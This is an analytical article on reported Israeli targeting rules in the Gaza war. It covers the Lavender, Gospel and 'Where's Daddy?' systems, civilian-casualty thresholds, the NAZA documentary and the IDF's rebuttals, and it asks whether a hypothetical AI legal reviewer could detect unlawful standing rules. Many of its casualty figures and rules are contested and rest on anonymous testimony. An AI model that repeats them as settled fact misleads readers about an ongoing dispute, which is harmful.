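# Reported Israeli targeting rules in Gaza as a test of whether AI could review the legality of strikes

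## AI-assisted targeting, strike approval and the law each strike must meet

In the military campaign Israel began in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence staff have used software to sort surveillance data and propose people and buildings to attack. Israeli insiders and journalists report that the strikes followed standing rules, which are directives covering a whole class of strikes. They say these rules allowed attacks based on weak evidence that someone was a fighter, even when many civilian deaths were expected. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this and says the casualty figures only determined how senior the approving officer had to be. The dispute raises the question of whether a legal reviewer who sees one strike at a time could tell if a standing rule was itself unlawful.

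That reviewer could be a military lawyer or, in principle, an AI system that reads the file on each proposed strike and assesses whether the strike is lawful. Such an AI reviewer is hypothetical. It would do a different job from the software in the reporting from Gaza, which helps intelligence staff find targets and does not assess legality.

### The software

Much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the independent magazine +972 that draws on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marks suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as potential bombing targets, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the output as a numerical score for how likely a person is to belong to an armed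 group. Officers choose the score above which they may mark someone as a target.

In a February 2023 talk, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology. The technique, positive-unlabelled learning, uses data on people the military already suspects and on many others whose status is unknown. An algorithm identifies characteristics the suspects share and scores everyone else by how closely they match. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, describes a very similar "target machine" and gives examples of what could raise a score, such as being in a chat group with a suspected militant or changing phones repeatedly. A high score therefore means that someone resembles existing suspects. That may be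 evidence of membership in a militant group, but many civilians also change phones, particularly in a war.

The IDF (2024), in an account of its data tools that it updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a general-purpose database in which analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. The account doesn't mention a score, but a database can hold one among its other data, so the two descriptions overlap more than the tone of the argument suggests. The sharper disagreement is about practice. The IDF cites a procedure that forbids analysts to identify a target from a database entry alone, whereas Abraham's sources said that officers treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision".

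The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, deals with buildings and other structures. According to Human Rights Watch, it processes surveillance data into lists of targets that include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", meaning civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The IDF says that the Gospel combines datasets and suggests objects that are more likely to have a military connection, which an analyst must then examine independently.

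"Where's Daddy?" helps operators time strikes by tracking the mobile phones of people already marked as targets. It alerts operators when a target enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details. Most of the reporting calls for the same caution. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, finds the public information on Lavender very limited and hard to verify.

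### How a strike gains approval

In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, for which two Israeli filmmakers interviewed 24 soldiers, won a prize at the Venice Film Festival. The military responded by describing how it approves strikes, and an unnamed Israeli military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* set out five stages. The account comes from one party to the dispute and describes how the process should run, but it is specific enough to show at which stage each decision is made.

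In the first stage, intelligence analysts compile material from intercepted communications, human informants and other sources. An intelligence officer who is not an analyst then verifies it and decides whether to designate the person or object for targeting. The IDF says a standard operating procedure of its Intelligence Directorate binds every intelligence officer and defines who and what may become a target: objects that make an effective contribution to military action, members of organized armed groups, and people who directly participate in hostilities. Any directive on how much evidence of membership is enough (the identification standard) also applies at this stage.

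In the next stage, planning, staff from outside intelligence choose the munition, the timing and the intended effect. Andersin cites earlier reporting that software is also used here, in a system called Fire Factory that calculates munition loads and assigns targets to aircraft. The planners also need a civilian-harm estimate, the number of civilians the strike is likely to kill or injure. Israeli soldiers call it "NAZA", after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, and American forces call it a collateral damage estimate. A military official told i24NEWS (2026), in *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process*, that an analyst's early figure can fall considerably by the end of planning, because planners narrow the target, change the weapon or receive newer evacuation data. Human Rights Watch examined an Israeli tool that tracked evacuation by locating mobile phones relative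 to cell towers, and warned that such approximate positions could lead commanders to believe an area was empty when it was not.

At the third stage, legal advisers review the intelligence and the plan. They can impose conditions or send the plan back. An AI reviewer would work at this stage from the same strike file, which covers the target, the evidence, the weapon, the civilian-harm estimate and the expected advantage. By then, the identification standard has already been applied, so the file describes the target as someone who met it.

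Ynetnews reported on one real document of this kind, which the military showed to journalists after an earlier operation. The target was a house that intelligence had identified as a weapons cache. The military's legal experts had required real-time observation, a night attack, and a warning by "knock on the roof", a low-impact or unarmed projectile that tells the occupants a real attack is coming. The name of the authorizing official was blacked out.

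At the fourth stage, the operational commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage and may approve the strike, reject it or return it for more work. Under a second standing rule, staff compare the estimate of civilian harm with a set figure, the civilian-harm threshold. According to The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a higher command must decide if the estimate is above the threshold, and the commander must still assess proportionality if it is below. The film presents such figures as permissions, including up to 20 expected civilian casualties for a junior operative, but the IDF rejects that reading.

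The fifth stage is reassessment in real time, when new surveillance shortly before the strike can lead the commander to change it or call it off. An AI reviewer that had cleared the original file would also need this information, or its opinion would be based on outdated facts.

The official who spoke to i24NEWS counted seven stages in the same process. He listed the verification of intelligence as its own stage and added a review after the strike, in which a separate unit assesses the outcome. He also said that the film's interviewees had all served at the first stage and could not know what happened later. The film's producer, Guardian News & Media, disputes this, saying in a statement in Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) that the interviewees included people who took part in final authorization.

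### Four legal duties

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not ratified it, but many of its rules on attacks also bind states as customary law. The IDF says that its directives require commanders to apply distinction, precautions and proportionality.

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50 adds that, in case of doubt, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". The Protocol does not set a percentage for how much doubt triggers this presumption. Human Rights Watch objects that Lavender's suspicion score creates a presumption that someone is a target, when the law presumes that they are a civilian. Whether the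 score does this depends on what the identification standard requires an officer to have besides it.

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I obliges those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking it. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) interprets this to mean that a check is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. For example, a commander may take into account that spending more time on each target means the same number of staff can process fewer targets.

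Wolf also argues that the duty covers every step at which a civilian could be targeted by mistake. The first step is deciding that a whole class of people, such as all active members of a given armed group, may lawfully be attacked. The later steps are choosing a method for sorting people into that class, choosing the characteristics to sort by, doing the sorting, and finding the person. Care at one step does not excuse carelessness at another. Wolf gives the example of lawyers who correctly judge a factory to be a military objective, and pilots who then bomb from so high up that they hit a similar civilian factory instead.

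*Other precautions.* Even against a verified military target, Article 57 requires attackers to "take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The lawyers' conditions for the weapons cache were such precautions. "Where's Daddy?" bears on the same duty, because a fighter at home at night is usually with his family. If the military could feasibly strike him elsewhere with a similar advantage, choosing the house may breach the law even if the expected deaths would pass the separate proportionality test.

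Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that "may be expected" from it would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty sets no permitted number of deaths. An attack expected to kill ten civilians might be lawful if the target is a command post in the middle of a battle, but unlawful if the target is a low-ranking member of an armed group asleep at home. The IDF accepts that commanders must assess proportionality for each attack "and not categorically".

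The words "expected" and "anticipated" also mean that a strike is judged on what the commander knew, or should have learned through feasible checks, when deciding. A strike may therefore have been lawful even if it killed many more people than anyone had reason to foresee, or unlawful even if it killed nobody. Footage of the strike on the weapons cache showed secondary explosions, which supported the intelligence, but the legality of the attack rested on the evidence in hand beforehand. Reviewing a strike in advance makes sense because the reviewer can have the same facts on which the law will later judge the commander, as long as the file is honest and reasonably complete.

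### Rules, orders and the AI reviewer

An order covers one strike on a particular house, at a particular time, with a particular bomb. A standing rule applies to many strikes, often without appearing in the orders for them. It can set how much evidence analysts need to classify a man as a fighter, or the civilian-harm estimate at which a commander must refer the decision upwards. The IDF (2024) said in response to a *New York Times* query that such directives do not replace the duty to follow the law of armed conflict, but add further restrictions on the military. If so, a commander cannot answer a charge of unlawful killing by saying that the estimated civilian harm was within the figure set by a rule.

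The distinction matters most for subordinates, who normally have to obey. An order is manifestly unlawful when it is so plainly illegal that a subordinate must refuse it and cannot use it as a defence. That standard developed around orders given to people, but a standing rule may never reach a subordinate as a specific order. For example, an analyst who applies a low identification standard adds an entry to a file, and somebody else orders the strike.

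As of 2025, no military appeared to use AI to decide whether targets are lawful. Wolf found some discussion of AI tools to support legal advice in military operations, but few concrete suggestions that states intended to use AI to judge which people or objects legally qualify as targets. He saw no sign that Lavender had played a substantial part in that judgment, and thought people had probably decided without software that Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives were lawful targets. His finding covers only what states have made public, and it applies more directly to defining targets than to reviewing complete strike files. The Israeli descriptions of the approval process mention legal advisers at the third stage but no AI there. Wolf writes that if states did give AI the legal judgment, they would have to decide what rate of false positives to accept, and a false positive in that judgment would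 wrongly approve a whole class of civilians for attack.

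## What insiders, documents and casualty records say about the rules

Most of what outsiders know about the standing rules comes from soldiers who worked under them and later spoke to one of two groups of journalists. Yuval Abraham has led the first group's work. For +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, he drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The Lavender investigation followed in April 2024 and drew on six officers who had all served in the war. In 2026, he and Rachel Szor released the film *NAZA*. The two directors write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* that they had already used some of the film's testimony in earlier reports, so a claim that appears in more than one of these works may come from a single person.

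The second group, reporters at the *New York Times*, published its findings on 26 December 2024. They interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped to select or approve targets, and reviewed dozens of military documents. According to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, they could give the exact hour of two orders, which witnesses could hardly have done from memory.

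### Who counted as a fighter

Before this war, Abraham's sources said, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the air force could kill in his own home even if civilians were present. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was senior, find out where he lived and confirm that he was at home. Staff could manage that for a few dozen names. After 7 October the military extended the category to members of Hamas's armed wing of any rank. Intelligence staff, who had not routinely tracked junior members, now had to find tens of thousands of them.

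One critical source, an officer whom Abraham calls A., accepted part of this change. He said that international law clearly permits killing any Hamas soldier, but he objected to the number of civilians who could die along with the soldier. Other sources objected to how the military identified Hamas soldiers.

For about the first two weeks, Lavender was used only as an aid. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the army let officers adopt Lavender's results without examining the underlying intelligence. The 10% error rate that many accounts cite is the share of the sample that failed this check. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list at its peak, about 3,700 of them were not affiliated with Hamas.

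Sampling error is a minor problem with that figure, since it would be about three percentage points either way for a sample of 400 people. What the checkers counted as correct matters more. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that the data scientists used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained Lavender partly on civil defence workers. If the checkers used the term as loosely, they would have counted rescue workers as correct identifications, and the true share of civilians on the list would have been above 10%.

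The cut-off score also changed. The system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and a senior officer, B., said that on days when targets ran short "we attacked at a lower threshold". People with lower ratings resemble known militants less, so they probably include more civilians, and a check made at one cut-off does not establish the system's accuracy at another. B. also said that most of the mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. A manual check of affiliation could miss this, because the listed name would be correct even though someone else was carrying the phone.

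B. also described spending about 20 seconds on each target. Sources said the protocol for junior operatives required staff to check only that the target was male, which they could do by listening to his voice. B. added that permission to bomb was still subject to an examination of collateral damage. His 20 seconds therefore cover the identification, and the rest of the approval took additional time.

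The military denies this account. The *Times* described Lavender as one of several databases, holding the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. That is closer to the IDF's description than to Abraham's, although six officers told the newspaper that these databases sometimes contained outdated information. An interviewee in *NAZA* gave an error rate of 15% and said Lavender attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. These figures may be consistent with the earlier ones, since one person can have several phones and the error rate depends on the cut-off.

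Some of what the witnesses describe was done without orders. One officer told Abraham he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. He said such decisions did not reach senior levels. A lawyer who had read every written directive might not have known about the additions.

### How many deaths officers could accept

The plainest description of a civilian-harm threshold appeared in +972 Magazine in November 2023. Five sources confirmed that the target file on a private home lists the number of civilians who may die under "collateral damage". One of them said that when the general directive became "Collateral Damage 5", staff could act on every file with a figure of five or less. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that during those operations a house marked five was not always approved, and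 that approval required a senior commander to be living there. He qualified his account of the current rules with "to my understanding".

A., one of Abraham's sources, said that in the first weeks of the war officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative "even without special permission", and that this was the policy for most of his service. B., another source, said the limit was 15 in the first week, when staff did not really count who was in a house. It then dropped to five, which ruled out many strikes when the whole family was at home, and later rose again. The sources also said that nobody weighed each operative's importance against the expected civilian deaths, which the military denies.

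The *Times* traced the figure of 20 to an order that Israeli commanders issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. In earlier operations, officers had approved most strikes only after determining that no civilians would be hurt. Some strikes could put up to five civilians at risk, and risking ten or more was rare. A senior officer told the newspaper that the military believed Israel faced an existential threat, including a possible Hezbollah invasion from Lebanon. The military wanted thousands of strikes in a short time, and senior commanders could not approve them all. According to Ynet, the order let mid-ranking officers approve such strikes. This fits the military's position that the figures only determine who may approve a strike.

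A further order, issued at 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, allowed strikes on Gaza to put a combined total of up to 500 civilians at risk per day. Twenty-five strikes that each endangered 20 civilians would have reached that limit. The military removed the daily limit two days later, leaving only the limit for each strike. Military sources told the *Times* that the daily limit had been a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argued that mid-level officers might have taken it as a quota of permissible deaths. Both may be right, since officers may not have understood the limit as it was intended.

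From November 2023 the military tightened the rules and halved the number of civilians officers could put at risk in attacks on low-level targets. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that the *Times* found the rules were still far more permissive than before the war.

These accounts conflict in some details. B. recalled a figure of 15 for the first week and said that real restrictions came only afterwards, whereas the order in the *Times* report set 20 within hours of the attack. Another of Abraham's sources, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Yet the army approved the wide use of Lavender only about two weeks into the war, and another source said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking system weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. Units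 may have worked under different figures, or some memories may be wrong. The evidence for a figure of 15 to 20 in the opening weeks is good, but the evidence for how long it lasted is much weaker.

The figures were higher for senior commanders. D., another intelligence source, described a calculation of how many civilians could be killed for a brigade commander and how many for a battalion commander. B. said staff knew that a strike on 2 December 2023, aimed at the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya Battalion, would kill more than 100 civilians. Another source said the army had authorized killing about 300 civilians in the 17 October strike on Ayman Nofal, who led the Central Gaza Brigade. A resident recalled about 50 bodies on the first day and said people dug for five days, so witnesses' counts do not confirm the figure of 300. The *Times* also found that senior officers had on a few occasions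 approved strikes they knew could endanger about 100 civilians or more.

Abraham compares this with the American campaign against Islamic State. Peter Gersten, a general who was a deputy commander in that campaign, told a defence magazine in 2021 that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians departed from procedure and that he needed special permission for it from the head of US Central Command. When the target was a low-level commander, the number of expected civilian deaths the Americans allowed was typically zero.

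### Homes, bombs and warnings

Whether a strike stayed under a threshold also depended on the target's location and the weapon used. Abraham's sources said that the military bombed suspected militants at home "as a first option" because surveillance could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house. Three of them said it used only unguided bombs against junior operatives, to save the expensive ones. The air force would therefore not bomb a junior operative who lived in a high-rise, where it would have needed a precise munition, but could destroy his whole building if it had only a few floors.

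The reasoning about high-rises shows that concern about civilian harm limited some strikes. It also shows that planners chose weapons by the target's rank, even where another weapon might have spared the neighbours. That choice is relevant to the duty to take precautions.

Early in the war, Omer Tishler, the chief of staff of the air force, confirmed to military reporters that the "roof knock" warning was no longer in use "where there is an enemy". He said the term belonged to rounds of fighting, not to war. The IDF said it still gave warnings by phone, text message and leaflet when circumstances allowed.

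The *Times* found that the military had targeted the same man under both the old practice and the new one. In 2014, before bombing the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the military phoned his neighbours and used the roof knock. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 it bombed a house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. Commanders had a military reason to drop the warning, because in 2014 it had let the target escape. Ynet's account of the *Times* findings doesn't include the number of deaths the officers expected in 2023, so the case is evidence about warnings but cannot settle whether anyone applied the figure of 20.

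### Anonymous witnesses

The insiders who gave Abraham the figures are anonymous, so readers cannot check whether they held jobs that would have let them know what they claim. *NAZA*'s directors say their interviewees feared retaliation by the state. The directors also chose not to dwell on the interviewees' motives, which they describe as a mixture of guilt, shame and, in some cases, professional pride.

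There are still reasons to take the witnesses seriously. Many incriminate themselves. One told Abraham that he had personally authorized the bombing of hundreds of private homes, which a man who only wanted to damage the army would have little reason to add. Not all of them condemn what they took part in. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source defended the error rate by saying that in war nobody has time to investigate every junior militant. All six officers agreed, to some degree, that Hamas puts tunnels and other military assets among civilians.

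What the insiders could know depended on their roles. An officer in a target room would know which figure applied there but might not see whether a commander or a lawyer later weighed the strike on its merits. The testimony is therefore stronger evidence that the figures existed than that nobody assessed proportionality. The interviewees who, according to the film's producer, were involved in final authorization would be better witnesses to whether anyone did.

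However, viewers cannot tell which ones they are. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* says the film gives no age, pseudonym or military role for most speakers, so it is hard to know how many people support a given claim. The 24 interviews also cover different subjects, from Lavender to the burning of homes by ground troops, so they cannot be counted as 24 accounts of the same rule. The newspaper adds that the film-makers did not ask the military for a response before releasing the film.

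The criticism is most serious for the film's best-known number, the approval of a strike expected to kill 500 civilians, which rests on one interviewee. According to The Times of Israel, the speaker said there was "an approval of, like, 500 for a single person", and the English subtitles made this firmer, saying there was approval once to kill 500 people for one human target. The film gives no date and does not name the target. The newspaper notes that no single strike in Gaza is known to have killed hundreds of people. The claim could still be true, because a commander can cancel an approved strike and an estimate can be too high, but a single undated recollection is not enough to establish it. Another interviewee described a strike on a senior Hamas officer in which the military expected up to 200 civilian deaths. He too gave no date or name, but his figure is within the range that other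 witnesses and the *Times* have reported for senior commanders.

In an essay for the day of the premiere, which did not reply to these points, the directors wrote that the film "focuses on orders, policies, and patterns of operation" and that the soldiers would speak only anonymously. They also conclude that the killing was itself the purpose and that the presence of a militant in the house was incidental. One officer's remark that "the objective is to destroy" supports this conclusion. Advance knowledge of the death toll does not support it by itself, because a commander who honestly applies the rule of proportionality must also estimate how many civilians a strike will kill.

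No documents have yet come out to fill the gaps. Nieuws.nl's *NAZA vanaf maandag gratis wereldwijd online te zien* reports that *The Guardian* moved the film's free online release from November to 7 December 2026 because of its long cinema run. The release plans described in ABC Audio's *‘NAZA’ sets global streaming release for free on ‘The Guardian’* (2026) include subtitles in more than 20 languages but don't include publishing orders or strike files.

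### Casualty records

Casualty records provide a check from outside the military on the insiders' testimony, but only an indirect one, because they show how many people died, while the rules concern how many deaths officers expected.

The *Times* article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites a figure from Airwars, a London-based monitoring group. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere in the world since its founding. Officers' new willingness to accept 15 or 20 deaths in a strike could explain the increase, but so could a much heavier bombardment under unchanged rules.

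Comparison with the 2014 war helps to separate these explanations. In 2014 Israel attacked between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in Gaza, and 20 families lost ten or more members. In the first 35 days of the new war it attacked about 15,000 targets, and by 11 November 2023 the UN had counted at least 312 families with losses on that scale. +972 Magazine gives all these figures, which work out to five to six times as many such families per target as in 2014. The larger number of attacks cannot explain this higher rate. Looser thresholds could explain it, but so could the end of roof knocks or displaced families crowding into relatives' homes.

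The figure of 20 in the standing rule was a ceiling, and the usual strike killed far fewer people. Airwars' 136 strikes are equal to about 1% of the roughly 15,000 targets. The periods do not match exactly and Airwars cannot have documented everything, but the great majority of attacks evidently killed fewer than 15 people.

Even for a single strike, outside estimates of the dead vary widely. For the bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, Airwars lists 126 to 143 civilians and 12 to 24 fighters killed. For a strike on al-Mawasi in July 2024, it lists 55 to 150 civilians and two to 12 fighters. In some cases, relatives recorded the names of the dead. *NPR investigation reconstructs one of the deadliest attacks in Israel's war* (Estrin, Wood and colleagues, 2025) reports that an Israeli strike on an apartment building in October 2024 killed 132 members of one family, and that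 the few survivors documented the dead. Such a list can carefully establish the toll without showing what information the officer who approved the strike had.

Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry reports about 73,000 dead over the whole war and does not separate fighters from civilians. The Israeli military considers the total largely accurate. The Times of Israel reports that senior officers estimate two to three civilians died for every fighter. That ratio would make civilians between two thirds and three quarters of the dead, or around 50,000 people.

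That estimate comes from the side with an interest in a low civilian share, which makes it useful as a minimum. But it depends on whom the officers count as a fighter. If analysts wrongly marked a man as a member of Hamas and the air force killed him, the estimate may count him as a fighter, and a loose identification standard would then lower the reported ratio. The estimate is also an average over the whole war, including the ground fighting, so it is weak evidence about any one rule. A ratio of two or three to one is possible with a ceiling of 20 or with no ceiling.

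### The reported rules and the military's answers

The table sets out each reported rule with the people who attest it and the military's position.

| Reported rule | Who attests it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Officers may target any member of Hamas's armed wing at home, whatever his rank | Abraham's sources; the *New York Times*, via Reuters | Confirms that the rules changed after 7 October; says that it attacks only military targets and operatives |
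| Officers may adopt Lavender's results after checking only that the target is male | Abraham's sources; the 20 seconds come from one of them | Denies it; says that an analyst must independently examine each target |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative | Two of Abraham's sources; an order of 7 October in the *New York Times* report, via Ynet; *NAZA* | Reinterprets it as a figure that decides who may approve; denies that officers skip the individual assessment |
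| More than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders | Several of Abraham's sources; the *New York Times*, via Ynet | Denies attacking when the expected harm is excessive |
| 500 civilian deaths for one target | One interviewee in *NAZA* | Rejects the film's account of how the figures work |
| Up to 500 civilians at risk per day across all strikes, removed after two days | An order of 8 October in the *New York Times* report, via Ynet | Military sources reinterpret the limit as a precaution to reduce the number of strikes |
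| Half the earlier figure for low-level targets from November 2023 | The *New York Times*, via Ynet and Reuters | Confirms only in general terms that the rules changed |
| Only unguided bombs for junior operatives | Three of Abraham's sources | Says in general terms that it devotes vast resources to minimizing civilian harm |
| No roof knock "where there is an enemy" | Omer Tishler, on the record, in +972 Magazine | Confirms it; says that it gave other warnings when circumstances allowed |

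## The view that the figures only decide who may approve a strike

The Israeli military accepts that its standing rules contained casualty figures, but denies that any figure determined whether a strike could go ahead. The IDF (2025) explained this position most fully in January 2025, responding to the *New York Times* report on the orders of October 2023. It said that every commander must assess the proportionality of each strike. It also said that the regulations determine which level of command may decide, and that a higher level must decide when the estimated civilian harm passes certain thresholds.

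Suppose, as an illustration, that a brigade commander may approve strikes estimated to kill up to 20 civilians. A strike estimated to kill 25 has to go to a more senior officer, who may approve or refuse it. The brigade commander can decide on a strike estimated to kill 12, but must still ask whether 12 deaths would be excessive for that target, and must refuse if they would.

### The military's statements

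In December 2024 the IDF had already attributed the restrictions in its directives to "various policy considerations", which it distinguished from the law. The January statement attributed the change in approval levels to the same emergency that a senior officer had described to the *Times*. It added that small units were fighting militants at close quarters, which made it hard for senior officers to control events. The military therefore adjusted its regulations, though it says it did not delegate every power of approval. It also said that the law does not limit the number or pace of lawful strikes, so the same rules can produce very different totals in a larger war.

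The military repeated the argument on 1 October 2026 in its response to *NAZA*. Fabian reports in *'Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous'* that the military said its directives "have never granted automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, whether 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. Jewish Telegraphic Agency reports that the military also denied ever having an approval threshold of 200. It said the real thresholds were "much lower" but did not disclose them. Twenty is much lower than 200, so this answer does not rule out 20 as the threshold for junior operatives.

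Other denials are also narrower than they seem. In January 2025 the IDF said that its regulations "do not generally authorize" an acceptable number of endangered civilians, but did not explain "generally". It also said that it had never authorized an attack expected to endanger more than 100 people if the attack "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander". The statement then describes strikes on senior figures who were with other militants in important military infrastructure, where the military accepted the possibility of multiple casualties because it expected a large advantage. A strike with several aims could therefore have been expected to endanger more than 100 people without contradicting the denial.

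The military makes a similar argument about identification. Three officers told the *Times* that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant merely because he was listed on Lavender. The IDF answered that it knew of no such cases and that such actions would breach its protocols. It could not examine the claim because the officers were anonymous, and it suggested that the officers might not have known about later checks by commanders.

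Abraham's sources instead described a general permission from the army to adopt Lavender's results. If they are right, the identification standard itself was weak, whereas if the military is right, any officer who relied on a listing alone broke a sound rule. The IDF page on data tools also rules out relying on a listing alone, but it cannot show which account is correct, because it describes the regulations in force when the military last updated it, in October 2026, and the disputed practice dates from late 2023.

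### Officers who defend the thresholds

Several retired American officers argued in The Cipher Brief that a civilian-harm threshold doesn't show whether a particular attack is proportionate. An attack on either side of the threshold may be lawful or unlawful, because proportionality depends on how the expected harm compares with the advantage of that attack, and the threshold covers only the harm. They regarded the threshold as a precaution because it sends riskier decisions to commanders with more experience and staff and a wider view of the campaign. They also thought it normal to raise thresholds for a ground campaign involving about 100,000 Israeli troops, because officers close to the fighting have to make urgent decisions.

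The officers objected that the *Times* listed strikes that killed many people but not the proposals that commanders rejected. Their complaint is reasonable, although the military holds the records needed to resolve it. Some of the officers' confidence in Israeli practice came from a visit during which the IDF briefed them on its operations.

Israelis who worked in the approval process describe the same mechanism. *The airstrikes we canceled*, a Times of Israel piece by a reservist in the air force's planning and operations directorate, calls the estimate "a brake, not a license". When it was high, planners chose a smaller munition, changed the angle or the timing, issued a warning or gave up the strike. After having requests refused more than once, the reservist began to ask only for strikes that would be approved, such as on an empty field or a road that enemy forces had not yet reached.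 The estimate for these was usually zero and occasionally in single digits.

This is first-hand evidence that estimates restrained some strikes, but it concerns fire support for ground troops, and the reservist accepts that strikes on senior commanders involve different proportionality calculations. The disputed figure of 20 concerns a third kind of strike, on junior operatives whom intelligence staff had traced to their homes.

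A former officer who coordinated civilian affairs in Gaza took part in dozens of discussions about targets. The officer writes in JNS's *What NAZA really means before the order to strike* that the estimate was neither a permit nor a quota, and that it could lead commanders to change, delay or cancel a strike. The officer names Gaza operations from 2008–09, 2012 and 2014, when, according to the *Times*, the limits were far lower than in October 2023. The testimony is therefore better evidence of how the system was meant to work than of how it worked under the new rules.

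The military also says it cancelled many strikes. The source who described the five stages to JNS said commanders cancelled or did not approve "numerous" proposals because of the risk to civilians. Defence sources told Ynetnews that during Operation Gideon's Chariots, an Israeli offensive in 2025, the approval process had disqualified hundreds of potential targets because of proportionality or because hostages might be present. Neither account gives the total number of proposals, and the second does not separate targets rejected because of the risk to civilians in Gaza from those rejected because of the risk to Israeli hostages.

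### The American cut-off value

The IDF calls its thresholds standard practice in Western militaries. The best-known precedent is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV, which the United States and its allies developed during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Commanders set the NCV, a number of expected civilian deaths or serious injuries, for a particular operation or kind of target. If the estimate for a strike exceeded it, the decision went further up the chain of command.

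Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, traces the idea partly to a 2001 incident in which American forces gave up a chance to strike the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because a military lawyer objected to the presence of four civilians. Commanders wanted something they could apply faster than an open-ended legal test, particularly against targets that appeared suddenly and left no time for legal advice.

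Armed forces keep these values secret, so the public knows only a few. Abraham cites the American general Peter Gersten, who put the value for a low-level commander at typically zero. Gersten put the value for Osama bin Laden at 30. Lattimer concludes that the median was in single digits, and that Britain and some other European countries accepted fewer casualties than the United States.

These differences support part of the Israeli argument. The allies applied the same rule of proportionality but chose different numbers, and those numbers changed between operations and over time. A country might set a low number to keep public support at home or to avoid turning the local population against its troops. A strike above that number would break the country's policy without necessarily breaking the law.

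But the American figures did more than determine who could approve a strike. One senior American commander said that the NCV helped to "objectively quantify proportionality". The gap between 30 and zero also suggests this. If a figure only determined which strikes needed a senior officer's approval, it could be set by the danger to civilians alone. A figure that rises with the importance of the target already includes a judgment about how many deaths that kind of target might be worth. A defender could reply that junior officers need less supervision when the military advantage is obvious, but that too relies on a general judgment somebody made before seeing the particular strike. The reported Israeli figures also rise with the target's rank.

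The United States reportedly removed the NCV from its doctrine in 2018, after the campaign that drove Islamic State out of Mosul. Thousands of civilians had died there and in Raqqa, and Lattimer quotes a description of this as "death by a thousand proportional strikes". The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm does not mention the NCV.

Critics had two main objections. One was that an upper limit drew attention away from the duty to avoid or at least minimize all civilian harm. If the limit is ten and the estimate is four, the limit gives an officer no reason to look for a smaller bomb that would reduce the estimate to one. The other was that officers could treat the limit as permission to kill up to that number of civilians. Both objections concern how officers behave once they have a number, so a correct definition in the regulations does not answer them. The history supports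 the military's claim that other armies have used such thresholds, but one of those armies apparently gave up its best-known threshold.

### Telling a limit on authority from a permission

The wording of a standing rule may not show how officers used it. Commanders could follow the rule "A brigade commander may approve strikes with an estimate of up to 20" after carefully assessing every file or without assessing any. Records of individual decisions would be more informative, especially the rejection rate below the threshold, the time spent on each file and the written reasons.

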